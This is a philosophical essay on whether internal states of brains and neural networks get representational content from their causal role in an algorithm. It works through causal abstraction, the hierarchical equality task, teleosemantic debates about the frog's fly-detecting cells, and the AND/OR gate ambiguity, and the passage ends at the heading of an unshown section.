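# Whether Internal States Gain Representational Content from Their Causal Role in an Algorithm

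## Vehicles, content and the question about causal role

A representation is a state or structure inside a system that stands for something, usually something outside the system. Neuroscientists describe certain cells in a rat's brain as representing places in a maze, and AI researchers describe activity inside a language model as representing whether a noun is singular or plural, or the pieces on a game board. In *Mental Representation*, Martínez (2025) calls such states a central though contested posit of cognitive science, used to explain how a person, an animal or a machine manages a task by describing computations over them. Researchers still disagree about what makes an internal state represent anything, and why it represents one thing and not another. One long-standing answer appeals to the state's causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025)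 give a recent version of that answer in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which ties causal roles to the algorithm that the system runs.

The answer matters because many explanations of behaviour depend on it. If we explain a child's choice by what she thought was in front of her, we assume that some state of the child has that content. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold that a language model must have both internal representations and stable dispositions to act if it is to have beliefs and desires. They connect beliefs and desires to whether such a system can be harmed and whether it might pursue goals that conflict with ours. If the test for representation is too easy to pass, such arguments start from a premise that nobody has established.

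### The fuel gauge

Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, introduced the idea with dashboard instruments. In a fuel gauge, the needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The content is what the position represents, for instance that the tank is half full. If the float in the tank jams and the needle stays at the halfway mark while the tank runs dry, the gauge misrepresents the tank as half full. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, makes the same distinction between vehicle and content. On her account, only the vehicle causes anything, while the content gives the condition under which the representation is accurate.

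Correlation alone does not determine what the needle of a fuel gauge represents. The needle's position correlates with the fuel level, but also with the current in the wire from the tank, the weight of the car, and (inversely) the distance driven since the last fill. Correlation also leaves no room for error. If the halfway position means whatever puts the needle there, it means "half full, or the float has jammed", and the gauge is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In Martínez's version, a white wall under a hidden red lamp puts an observer in the same state as a red wall would.

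Some fields work with a loose notion of representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". In the most permissive sense it finds, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this sort of usage for engineering, where a "representation" is just an internal encoding that a model can work with. They object when people move from this usage to claims about what models represent in the philosopher's sense, because the correlations do not support those claims.

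A fuel gauge represents fuel because its manufacturer built it to show fuel and drivers read it that way. Brain states have no such outside reader, so many theorists look for a use inside the system itself. Dretske illustrates the wrong sort of use with a photograph of a black horse, hung to cover a hole in the wall. The photograph has content, but that content is irrelevant to its job, since a picture of a white cow would have covered the hole as well. For an internal state to count as a cognitive representation, he argues, the features that carry the information must be the ones that help to control behaviour. Carrying usable information is not enough to meet this demand because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a state can hold task-relevant information in a format that later stages of processing could exploit, and still go unused.

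### A task with shapes and faces

In 1983, the psychologist David Premack devised a task that has become a standard test case for abstract inner representations. A participant sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because both pairs match. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a square shown with a smiling face and a frowning face, because both pairs differ. It is "no" for two diamonds shown with a smiling face and a frowning face, because only the diamonds match. Researchers call this the hierarchical equality task because participants must judge a relation between relations.

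The evidence is mixed on Premack's suspicion that only creatures with language could do it. Much of that evidence comes from a related task in which the participant sees one pair and then picks another pair that shows the same relation. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, reported success in capuchin monkeys. Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, found that four-year-olds failed when "same" meant "same kind of thing", though four- and five-year-olds succeeded after training with nouns.

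How might anyone who succeeds be doing it? Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit with three identical gates. Each gate takes two values, gives 1 if they are equal and gives 0 if they are not. For a version with two shapes and two expressions, it looks like this:

| Variable | Where its value comes from | When it equals 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | the two shapes | the shape is a diamond (0 for a square) |
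| A3, A4 | the two faces | the face is smiling (0 for a frown) |
| B1 | a gate comparing A1 and A2 | A1 and A2 are equal |
| B2 | a gate comparing A3 and A4 | A3 and A4 are equal |
| C | a gate comparing B1 and B2 | B1 and B2 are equal |

This algorithm is also a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and then computing the remaining variables from them. Two diamonds, a smile and a frown give inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. C is therefore 0, which means "no".

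Treating an algorithm as a causal model means considering what would happen if something in it were different. An intervention overrides the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. In the example just given, holding B2 at 1 changes C to 1, although the faces still differ. While B2 is held at 1, changing the faces has no effect on C, but changing one of the shapes still changes C. An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run. For example, B2 could take the value it would have with two frowning faces, which is also 1.

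Interventions matter because behaviour often fits more than one algorithm. For example, a rival circuit could compare A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, matching a shape against a face each time, and then compare the two results. It would give the same answer as the first circuit on all sixteen possible inputs, because each circuit in effect checks whether the number of 1s is even. (This coincidence disappears once there are more than two shapes or expressions.) But neither of the rival's intermediate variables tracks whether the faces match. An experimenter can therefore tell the two circuits apart by changing their intermediate values, though not by observing only inputs and answers.

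### Networks and recodings

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit computes a number by multiplying the numbers in the previous layer by a set of weights, adding up the results and passing the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final layer mostly gives the right answers.

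Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, trained a network of this sort on hierarchical equality. The network took four objects, each a list of ten numbers, passed them through two intermediate layers of 100 units each, and output a yes or a no. It needed more than 20,000 examples to reach its best performance, far more than a person would, but it then handled objects that had never appeared in training. A network with a single intermediate layer needed nearly 100,000. The researchers had guessed that one layer was too shallow for a task that splits naturally into comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results. But nobody had built a B1 or a B2 into the deeper network, and its success does not show that training produced them.

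Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a trained network, including every weight, but still lack an account of the principles behind its behaviour. An algorithm such as the three-gate circuit would be such an account, but it is hard to know where in the network to look for the algorithm's variables.

At any moment the 100 numbers in a layer fix a point in a space of 100 dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. The obvious place to look for a variable is a single unit, which amounts to one axis of that space. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can fail. The network should answer "yes" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, equal 1. The natural algorithm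 copies each input and then checks that both copies are 1. The network has two intermediate units, with these values:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "yes" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, and it is correct on all four possible inputs. An interchange intervention can test whether h₁ is the copy of x₁. On the input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Replacing h₁ with 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1), makes the sum 1.54, so the output is still "no". In the algorithm, changing the copy of x₁ from 0 to 1 would change the output to "yes", so h₁ is not the copy.

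The network still contains the copy. The weights only rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the pair of numbers back gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we swap the first coordinate and rotate the pair forward again, the network outputs "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

A rotation is a linear recoding, which means each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones and straight lines stay straight. Non-linear recodings can bend those lines. A mild example is describing a point on a map by its distance and direction from the town hall, while more extreme recodings scatter neighbouring points. An alignment map is any invertible recoding that exposes the variables to be matched to an algorithm.

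Researchers tend to favour linear recodings, partly for convenience and partly because a unit starts by taking a weighted sum, so the next layer can use a quantity that varies along a straight line in a single step. Baker and colleagues give the standard example from vision. The signals leaving the retina contain the information about which object is in view, but the brain must process them further before a linear decoder could read it. A sufficiently elaborate non-linear recoding could also extract the object's identity from the retinal signals, but the recoding itself would then be recognising the object, and it would be odd to credit the retina with the result.

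### Three claims about B2

Like Geiger, Harding and Icard, we assume that the circuit's inputs and output already have content. A1 and A2 represent shapes, A3 and A4 represent facial expressions, and C represents the answer. How the inputs get their content is a separate hard problem. This assumption doesn't assign any content to B2, so we need a reason to think B2 means that the two faces have the same expression.

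They answer that B2's position in the circuit is enough to give it content. When the circuit runs normally, B2 equals 1 exactly when the faces match, so it carries that information, and the circuit uses the information because C depends on B2. B2 can also be wrong. If it is held at 0 while both faces are smiling, C gives the wrong answer because B2 misrepresents the faces as different. If a brain or a network runs this algorithm, the part that plays B2's role inherits B2's content.

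The error in that example comes from an experimenter's intervention, and ordinary errors are harder to account for. A network might follow the circuit except for one pair of faces, which differ but put the network in the state it normally enters when faces match. The network seems to have misrepresented this pair, but a slightly different algorithm, with the exception written into the rule for B2, fits the network perfectly and implies no error. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, for intermediate states, the possibility of error therefore seems to depend on preferring some algorithms to others that fit better, perhaps because the preferred algorithms are simpler or because the wider system tends to correct the mistake. This is a substantial concession, since it means that causal role can fix content only with help from some further standard for choosing the algorithm.

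The view under examination combines three claims:

1. Causal role confers content. A state such as B2 represents what it does because of what causes it and what it causes.
2. An algorithm tells us which parts of the system are the variables. Until we have one, we do not know which states to ask about.
3. Looser rules for matching algorithms to systems admit more representational claims.

Geiger, Harding and Icard write that the algorithmic description "helps carve the agent into causally relevant variables in the first place". The tiny network is an example. Examining its two units separately wouldn't suggest that the interesting quantities lie at 20 degrees to the units' axes. The algorithm specified which quantities to look for.

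One can accept either of the first two claims without the other. Egan describes an adding machine with two mappings, one from physical states to numerals and one from numerals to numbers. The first mapping identifies the vehicles and the second gives their content. Someone could agree that an algorithm is the right guide to the vehicles and still think that their content comes from elsewhere, such as evolutionary history or the interests of the scientist explaining the system. Someone else could hold that causal role confers content on individual neurons or brain areas, which anatomists can identify without an algorithm.

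The third claim depends on the other two. On this account, a system implements an algorithm when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, which roughly means that matching interventions on the two give matching results. What counts as a match depends on which recodings are allowed. The tiny network implements its natural algorithm if rotations are allowed, but not if only single units may serve as variables. Allowing more recodings makes more algorithms fit the same network, and if playing a role in an algorithm is enough for content, the network's states gain more contents as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn of "an excess of representational claims". The extreme case is a triviality argument, on which nearly every system runs nearly every algorithm. A defender of the first claim then has to explain why a rotation reveals a variable that was already in the network, while a sufficiently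 contorted recoding merely creates one.

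## Philosophical arguments from upstream causes and downstream effects

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite both B2's causes and its effects to argue that it means the faces match. Philosophers have disagreed since about 1980 over how much causes and effects each contribute to a state's meaning, and they have used the same animal as an example for most of their theories.

Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves across its field of view, and their firing makes the frog snap. In a pond this usually gets the frog a fly, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Philosophers in this debate accept these facts but disagree about whether the firing represents a fly, food or just a small dark moving thing. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the firing is a misrepresentation if its content is "fly" or "food", but it is accurate if its content is "small dark moving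 thing", even though the frog gets no food.

### What sets the cell off

On the simplest upstream theory, a state represents whatever causes it, which means the frog's cell could never be wrong. This is called the disjunction problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat, but the theory implies that her state means "a cat or a small fox", so she has made no mistake.

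As with the fuel gauge, correlation doesn't settle what the cell's firing represents, because the firing correlates with flies, food, small dark moving things and a pattern of light on the retina. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, points out that we can't just pick the strongest correlation. A state that roughly correlates with predators may correlate more tightly with a pattern of shadow on the animal's retina, yet the predator is the more plausible content. A state can represent a predator even when it signals only a small chance of one. Artiga and Sebastián (2020), in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, conclude that functions must supplement, or perhaps replace, accounts based on information alone.

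Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, explains why no single relation to the world can account for representation. Something can fail to be a true representation either because it is false or because it is not a representation at all. A theory that describes only how true representations relate to the world therefore cannot distinguish the frog's false alarms, which are false representations, from pebbles, which represent nothing.

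A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, and an internal state might likewise fail to do what it is for. Teleosemantic theories of content use this distinction between what a state does and what it is for. Most of them take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection or learning favoured it for doing.

Dretske's version starts from a strict notion of information. A state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given R and certain background conditions, the probability of C is 1. A state cannot indicate C falsely in this sense, because a state that occurs without C does not indicate C. But a state can have the function of indicating C and fail to do so, and Dretske holds that to represent C is to have that function.

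He also raised a difficulty for this proposal, using the example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment that contains little oxygen. An experimenter can use a bar magnet to draw the bacteria upwards, which kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment is if their function is to indicate it, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating both, because they indicate the sediment by indicating the field.

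Adding a second detector would not by itself make the content determinate, because a bacterium that also responded to light could still have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 Dretske therefore proposed that determinate content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same distant condition. If conditioning can keep adding new cues, the state has no fixed list of nearby cues to represent, and only the distant condition stays constant. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning still does not ensure that a state can misrepresent. The learning requirement also implies, awkwardly, that if the frog's cell is innate and the frog cannot learn new cues for it, the cell represents nothing determinate. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, which leaves the cell's content as ambiguous as that of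 the bacterium's magnets.

Karen Neander argues that the cell in the frog's visual system represents a small, dark, moving thing, because selection favoured the system for responding to those features. On her account, a system responds to something only if that thing causes it to change. An object's being small, dark and moving affects the frog's visual system, but its being nutritious does not. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity to nutritiousness, because no frog ever had one.

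Neander adds a clause about means and ends to keep that reasoning from implying that the content is the light on the retina, to which the system also responds. She argues that the system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so the object is the content. Some critics doubt that the clause is consistent with the rest of her theory, but others defend it.

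On this view, errors are rarer but still occur. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual mistake. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and in those cases the cell misrepresents what is there.

### What the snap achieves

Millikan focuses on a representation's downstream effects. On her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a representation stands between a producer that generates it and a consumer that responds to it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives an example of how a consumer can fix content. Vervet monkeys run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is present.

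The frog's consumer is the machinery that turns the cell's signal into a snap, and its function is to supply the frog with food. To find the signal's content, we look at the past occasions on which snapping helped ancestral frogs survive and reproduce, and ask what the signal had to correspond to for the snap to help. It had to correspond to food within reach, since snapping at a pellet would not have helped. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time. More complicated signals need a more complicated correspondence. When a honeybee dances to direct other bees to nectar, the length and direction of its run vary with the distance and direction of the source. The right rule for reading the dance is the one that must hold for the other bees to find the nectar in the usual way.

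On this theory, the signal can represent food without guaranteeing it, as long as the two occurred together often enough for frogs to benefit. The theory also explains why the signal represents food in the pond rather than light or a retinal image, neither of which can feed a frog.

However, the cell's firing has a chain of effects, and each depends on different conditions. The firing leads to a snap, the snap to a catch, the catch to a meal, and the meal to a better chance of leaving offspring. A catch requires only a small object within reach. A meal requires the object to be edible, and survival also requires that it be free of disease and that no crow be nearby. Every step also requires oxygen and gravity, which nobody thinks the cell represents. Selection favoured the cell for the whole chain, so if we know only what its effects were good for, we can't tell which of these conditions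 it represents.

Interpreters of Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity by counting only conditions specific to the signal, since both are present whether or not the cell fires. To exclude the disease and the crow, Millikan argues that the cell could represent "healthy food with no crow about" only if the visual system were sensitive to something that carried that information, and nothing reaching the frog's eye does. This reply is reasonable, but it uses an upstream fact to narrow a content that the downstream facts left too broad. Neander's account, conversely, relies on a downstream fact, since selection favoured a response to small dark moving things only because eating them often nourished the frog.

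The two theories disagree more sharply about the kimu, a species Pietroski invented. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. On Neander's, it represents red. Pietroski thinks Millikan's answer revises our ordinary explanations too radically. He points out that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the result and replies that a state need not represent what triggers it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not represent food, because nobody can see nutritiousness.

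Agar and Martínez take intermediate positions on what the frog's state represents. Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that contributed to selection. Martínez argues for something like "fly", on the grounds that the natural kind explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes with being nutritious.

### Causal roles without a history

Neander's and Millikan's theories both depend on facts about ancestral frogs. Robert Cummins and Ned Block appeal to the roles a state has now, so their views are closer to the claim about B2.

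Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, starts with an adding machine. Addition relates numbers, but a machine contains only physical states, such as button presses and displays. It adds because there is an interpretation, a mapping from its states to numbers, under which pressing the buttons for n and m normally produces the display for n + m. If someone had mislabelled the buttons and crossed the wires to the display, we could still discover what each state represents by finding the mapping under which the machine adds. According to Cummins, there is no further fact about what the states represent.

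The same approach gives the frog's cell several contents. The frog's internal steps can be interpreted as tracking the appearance and disappearance of small dark moving things, which they match almost perfectly, or of food, which they match less well. Cummins would count the cell as a good representation of small dark moving things and a poorer representation of food, and he thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which one it "really" represents. His account of functions is relative in a similar way. A part's function is its contribution to whichever activity of the whole we are analysing, so its function may change when we turn from how frogs see to how they feed.

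Cummins treats misrepresentation as imperfect simulation, which comes in degrees. The system always simulates some other target better, just as one can always write an exception into the rule for B2 so that an apparent error no longer counts as one. Cummins doesn't think this matters, because an adding machine simulates many functions besides addition and we can still explain its sums by saying that it adds.

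On this view, states acquire content easily, but Cummins does not accept every interpretation. If we interpreted an adding machine as a multiplier, the display "4" would have to mean 4 when we enter 2 and 2, but 3 when we enter 1 and 3. We could assign those meanings only by ignoring the display and multiplying the inputs ourselves. Cummins therefore allows only "direct" interpretations, though he admits that he can't define them. His informal rule is that "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function". The same rule explains why we shouldn't say that the retina recognises objects when an elaborate recoding has done the recognising.

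Cummins argues that the way a larger system uses a state does not narrow the choice of interpretations. If "use" means further computation, then whatever uses the state is just another part of the program, and the longer program also has several interpretations. If "use" means evolutionary use, selection acts on the physical state, which is the same whichever content we assign. A robot picks up rubbish equally well whether we interpret it as simulating the rubbish or as simulating a numerical function with the same structure.

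The argument about evolution is weaker than the one about computation. Millikan needs a condition that explains why snapping helped frogs get food, but she does not need selection to detect contents. Numbers cannot explain why snapping helped, so her theory can exclude numerical interpretations that Cummins has to admit, though only by adding facts about the past.

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes a view on which the meaning of a representation is its role in the agent's perception, thought and decision-making, including its role inside a brain or a computer. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recommends this view as a theory of meaning for the foundations of cognitive science. The role includes both what the representation does and what it would have done if the stimuli or other states had been different. Intervening on a circuit is one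 way to find out what it would have done.

As Cummins explains, Block distinguishes a "short-armed" causal role, which stays inside the head, from a "long-armed" one, which extends into the world. A frog that lived among drifting pellets and got its meals from a keeper could have a cell with exactly the same short-armed role as a wild frog's, so this role can't make the cell mean "fly" or "food". The long-armed role includes the insect, its darkness and motion, the catch and the meal, but it doesn't determine which of these is the content.

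Role theories work better for abstract contents. Shea thinks they have had little success in explaining content, "except perhaps for the logical constants", which are words like "and" and "if". Ordinary concepts have many links to one another, and it is hard to say which of these fix their meaning. The threat that all of them do is a serious objection to role theories. But the meaning of "and" plausibly lies in the inferences we make with it, and B2 is more like "and" than like the frog's cell. Once A3 and A4 represent the two expressions, a gate that gives 1 exactly when they are equal works much like "if and only if", so far less of its content is left for history to determine.

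Anyone who defines content by causal role must say which causes and effects belong to the role. Cummins observes that a computational state always has many causal relations that are irrelevant to the computation. A firing cell, for example, uses energy and slightly warms the tissue around it. We cannot exclude these relations by counting only the causes and effects that the state has *as a representation*, because that would use content to define the role that was supposed to explain it. An algorithm avoids this circle because it specifies the relevant variables and the links between them without reference to what they mean. This gives some support to the second of the three claims about B2, that we can use the algorithm to identify which parts of the system to ask about.

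### Shea's combination of the two

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea uses both upstream relations and downstream results to explain content. His theory responds to a worry he raised in 2013. A complete wiring diagram in principle already explains how a system's inputs lead to movements, so what do we gain by labelling parts of the diagram with contents? Shea answers that the labels show how the internal process accomplishes a task in the outside world.

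The theory therefore begins with the task. Shea says a system has a *task function* when it produces some outcome robustly and the past benefits of such outcomes help explain why it produces them now. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and under a range of external conditions. The past benefits can work through natural selection, the survival of the individual or learning from feedback. Shea also allows for deliberate design.

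One of his imaginary systems is a plant that opens its flowers by day and closes them at night. If the plant relies only on changes in temperature, closing its flowers is an evolutionary function but not a task function, because a single kind of input controls it. If the plant is also sensitive to light, it has two ways of detecting the evening, and closing its flowers becomes a very simple task function.

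The next part of Shea's account is what he calls *exploitable relations*, which are relations between internal states and the world that the system can use. The main one is correlation. Another is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. A state always correlates with too many things for correlation alone to fix its content, so Shea adds that the correlation that fixes content is the one that directly explains how the internal algorithm performs the task. A correlation does not qualify if it helps explain success only through another correlation.

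Rupert's (2021) commentary on Shea's book, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a simplified case of Shea's that shows how this works. Experimenters train people to sort images into As and Bs. Each person's brain forms hidden units between the units that detect visual features and the final response, and the activity of these hidden units correlates with particular images, such as a4. The hidden units fall into two clusters, one that causes the response "A" and one that causes "B". A person who responds "A" to a4 might then put it into bin A.

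People now sort the images this way because they were rewarded for it during training, and they can do it for many different images, so sorting is a task function. We can describe the algorithm without mentioning content: a unit becomes active, and which of two clusters it belongs to determines the response. The algorithm earned rewards because the unit that leads to bin A was active when a4 was on the screen, so that unit represents a4. The unit's activity also correlated with a pattern of light in the person's eye, but the light helped only because it came from a4.

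Shea's reasoning seems to apply to a network that learns hierarchical equality from feedback. If some state in the network plays B2's role, its correlation with matching faces explains how the network came to answer correctly, so the state represents the faces as matching. Only experiments can show whether a given network contains such a state.

Shea gives two answers about what the frog's internal state represents, both of which appear in Sánchez's *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*. The first is "nutritious flying object", because selection favoured the snap for bringing in something nutritious, and the object's being a fly or a black dot explains that benefit only through its being nutritious. Elsewhere Shea considers the whole animal and concludes that the content is "fly". The frog has other internal states for other kinds of prey, and if they all meant "object worth eating",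 we would lose the differences between them. The correlation with flies therefore better explains how the frog feeds itself.

### Whether history and present wiring fit together

Sánchez argues that the historical and non-historical factors in Shea's account of content never really combine. If two factors jointly fix content, neither should be enough alone, and adding the second should settle something the first left open. He finds that Shea's examples fail this test in different ways.

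In one of Shea's examples, activity in an area of the parietal cortex correlates with the number of items a person perceives, whether they are objects, flashes or tones. Participants learn to report the number by pressing a button for things they see and moving a slider for sounds. Shea concludes that the area represents number in general, rather than the number of objects on some occasions and the number of tones on others. Sánchez objects that we can credit the participants with one task, "report the number of items", only if we have already decided that the area represents number in general. Otherwise, they have two tasks. Shea's conclusion would then rest entirely on present facts about the brain, not on the history of learning.

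He finds the reverse with the frog. The history of selection determines whether the cell is for catching flies or for catching anything worth eating. Selection favoured catching flies if it mattered that the prey were flies, and catching food if worms would have done as well. Either way, that history settles the content, so correlation isn't needed to determine it.

Sánchez makes a similar complaint about what qualifies a system as having representations at all. If any behaviour that selection favours counts as robust, then requiring robustness as well as a history of selection is redundant. If robustness requires two channels of detection, as in the plant, then we can establish it from the plant's present wiring, without the history. Shea told Sánchez in correspondence that robustness and history are distinct concepts, that laws of nature tend to make them occur together, and that robustness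 is a matter of degree. Sánchez replies that a lawful connection between wiring and history does not make history part of what determines whether a system has representations.

That reply gives too little weight to history. Suppose that the plant's response to cold and darkness also makes its petals fade. Both channels produce the fading, so it is as robust as the closing of the flowers, but it doesn't benefit the plant and can't count as a success or a failure. The two channels show that an outcome is reliable, but we need something else, such as past benefits, to show that it is an achievement.

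A defender of Shea can make the same point about content by varying one factor at a time. In the first case, two ponds have identical frogs, and the small dark insects in both are edible but also destroy frogs' eggs. The snap spread in one pond because the insects were food, and in the other, where food was plentiful, because it protected the eggs. The wiring and the correlations are the same, but a different correlation explains the success in each pond, so the contents differ. In the second case, a single frog has one state for flies and another for worms, and selection favoured both because they brought in food. The benefit is the same, but the correlations distinguish the states. Sánchez could answer that a fuller history would also distinguish them, since one state led to catching flies and the other to catching worms, but that history already includes the correlations.

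So history and correlation can each make a difference independently. The defence does not settle which of Shea's two answers about the frog to accept, and it leaves Sánchez's objection about number mostly unanswered. Sánchez also complains that Shea sometimes uses scientists' own descriptions of what a brain area tracks to choose between contents, but a theory that was supposed to justify such descriptions can't rely on them.

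Rupert doubts that representation has any essential link with success. People who are shown the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it become more likely to write "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. Psychologists explain such effects with representations, yet writing "lamp" is neither an achievement nor a failure. The same is true of much of what they study, from delusions to absent-minded doodles. Rupert grants that Shea might be able to find success in the smaller computations that produce the behaviour, but he suspects that the brain's computations are too noisy and changeable for this to work in every case.

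Shea also rejects the view that causal role alone confers content, because he thinks history matters. He accepts that an exact copy of an animal, assembled by chance in a swamp, would at first represent nothing, because it would have no past to make some of its outcomes count as successes. It could gain content after a short period of learning from feedback. By the same reasoning, if a random process happened to produce the exact weights of a trained network, the new network would give the same answers and respond to every intervention in the same way, but it would lack the original's contents. Someone who holds that B2's place in the circuit is sufficient for its content has to say that the two networks represent the same things.

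### How far cases can take the argument

Intuitions about Swampman tend to favour causal role. In Donald Davidson's version of the story, an accidental collision of particles produces a perfect replica of Davidson, whose friends notice no difference. Most people find it hard to believe that this replica has no thoughts. Millikan and Neander answer that theories of content are like theories about the nature of water. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could exist without H₂O, but that was false. If content depends on history, as membership of a species does, the intuition about Swampman may be false too. This is a fair defence, but a theorist who dismisses our reactions to Swampman can't put much weight on our reactions to frogs or kimu when those reactions support the theory.

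Cases are at their best against general claims. Joan and the fox are enough to refute the theory that a state represents whatever causes it, provided we agree that Joan can be wrong. The bacteria show that a function of indicating something may not settle what that something is. Neither argument depends on a delicate intuition. The frog is a different matter, as the spread of answers suggests:

| Theory | What the frog's cell represents | Is firing at a pellet an error? |
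|---|---|---|
| Dretske, with the learning requirement | nothing determinate, if the cell is innate | no answer |
| Neander | a small dark moving thing | no |
| Millikan | frog food | yes |
| Martínez | a fly | yes |
| Cummins | different things under different interpretations | depends on the interpretation |
| Block | no single one of these | no answer |
| Shea | a nutritious flying object, or a fly | yes |

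All of these theorists expect the frog to snap at the pellet, so watching more frogs would not change their views. Neander has looked for other evidence in how vision scientists explain what animals see. According to mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features before properties such as its food value, which favours her answer over Millikan's. Bergman suggests instead that the cell's content is slightly indeterminate, like that of vague words, which would explain why philosophers still disagree about it.

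The three-gate circuit still has a small version of the frog problem. B2 equals 1 when the two faces match, and also when an even number of them are smiling. If every face either smiles or frowns, these conditions agree on every input, so intervening on B2 cannot determine which one it represents. Adding a third expression would separate them, because a frowning face and a surprised face do not match, but the number of smiles is zero, which is even.

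## Philosophical arguments that causal role is not enough

B2 concerns faces, whether it represents that they match or that an even number of them are smiling. But we know this only because we assumed that A3 and A4 represent facial expressions. Without that assumption, we could infer much less about what B2 represents from its causal role.

### One gate, two functions

Computers contain gates that respond to voltages. In one common type, the output voltage is high if both input voltages are high, and low otherwise. What this gate computes depends on which voltage we read as 1:

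| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

Some logic gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage means 1 and low means 0, such a gate computes AND. If high voltage means 0 and low means 1, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The causes and effects are the same on both readings, so no intervention on the wires could show which reading is right.

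Larger circuits are ambiguous too. If we swap 1 and 0 throughout a circuit of AND and OR gates, every AND becomes an OR and every OR becomes an AND, and the new description is as consistent as the old one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes a similar point about representations in general. Even if a state's meaning came from its relations to other states, indefinitely many networks of meanings would be equally coherent. Something outside the network must determine which of them fits our world.

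The same is true of B2. Suppose one camera sets A3 and another sets A4, each to a high voltage for a smile, and B2 is high when A3 and A4 are equal. If we reverse the second camera so that it sends a high voltage for a frown, B2 will be high when the expressions differ, though nothing inside the circuit has changed. If we connect the same wires to sensors on two greenhouse windows, B2 will have nothing to do with faces. We can tell from B2's role inside the circuit that it compares two things, but not what those things are.

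Geiger, Harding and Icard's claim is therefore about how content passes from a system's inputs and outputs to its interior. The content of the inputs and outputs needs some other source, such as outside causes, useful effects or history. Suppose each input of the ambiguous gate goes high when a different clerk turns a key, and a high output opens a vault. We can then say what all three voltages stand for. It also no longer matters whether we call the gate AND or OR, since "the vault opens if both clerks turn their keys" and "the vault stays shut if either clerk doesn't turn their key" describe the same arrangement.

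The gate also complicates the comparison between B2 and the word "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that relations among states may be enough for meaning in the special case of logical words. But those relations can be enough only once we know which states count as true and which as false. Some philosophers go further and use content to decide which computation a system performs.

### Twin Earth and the credit score

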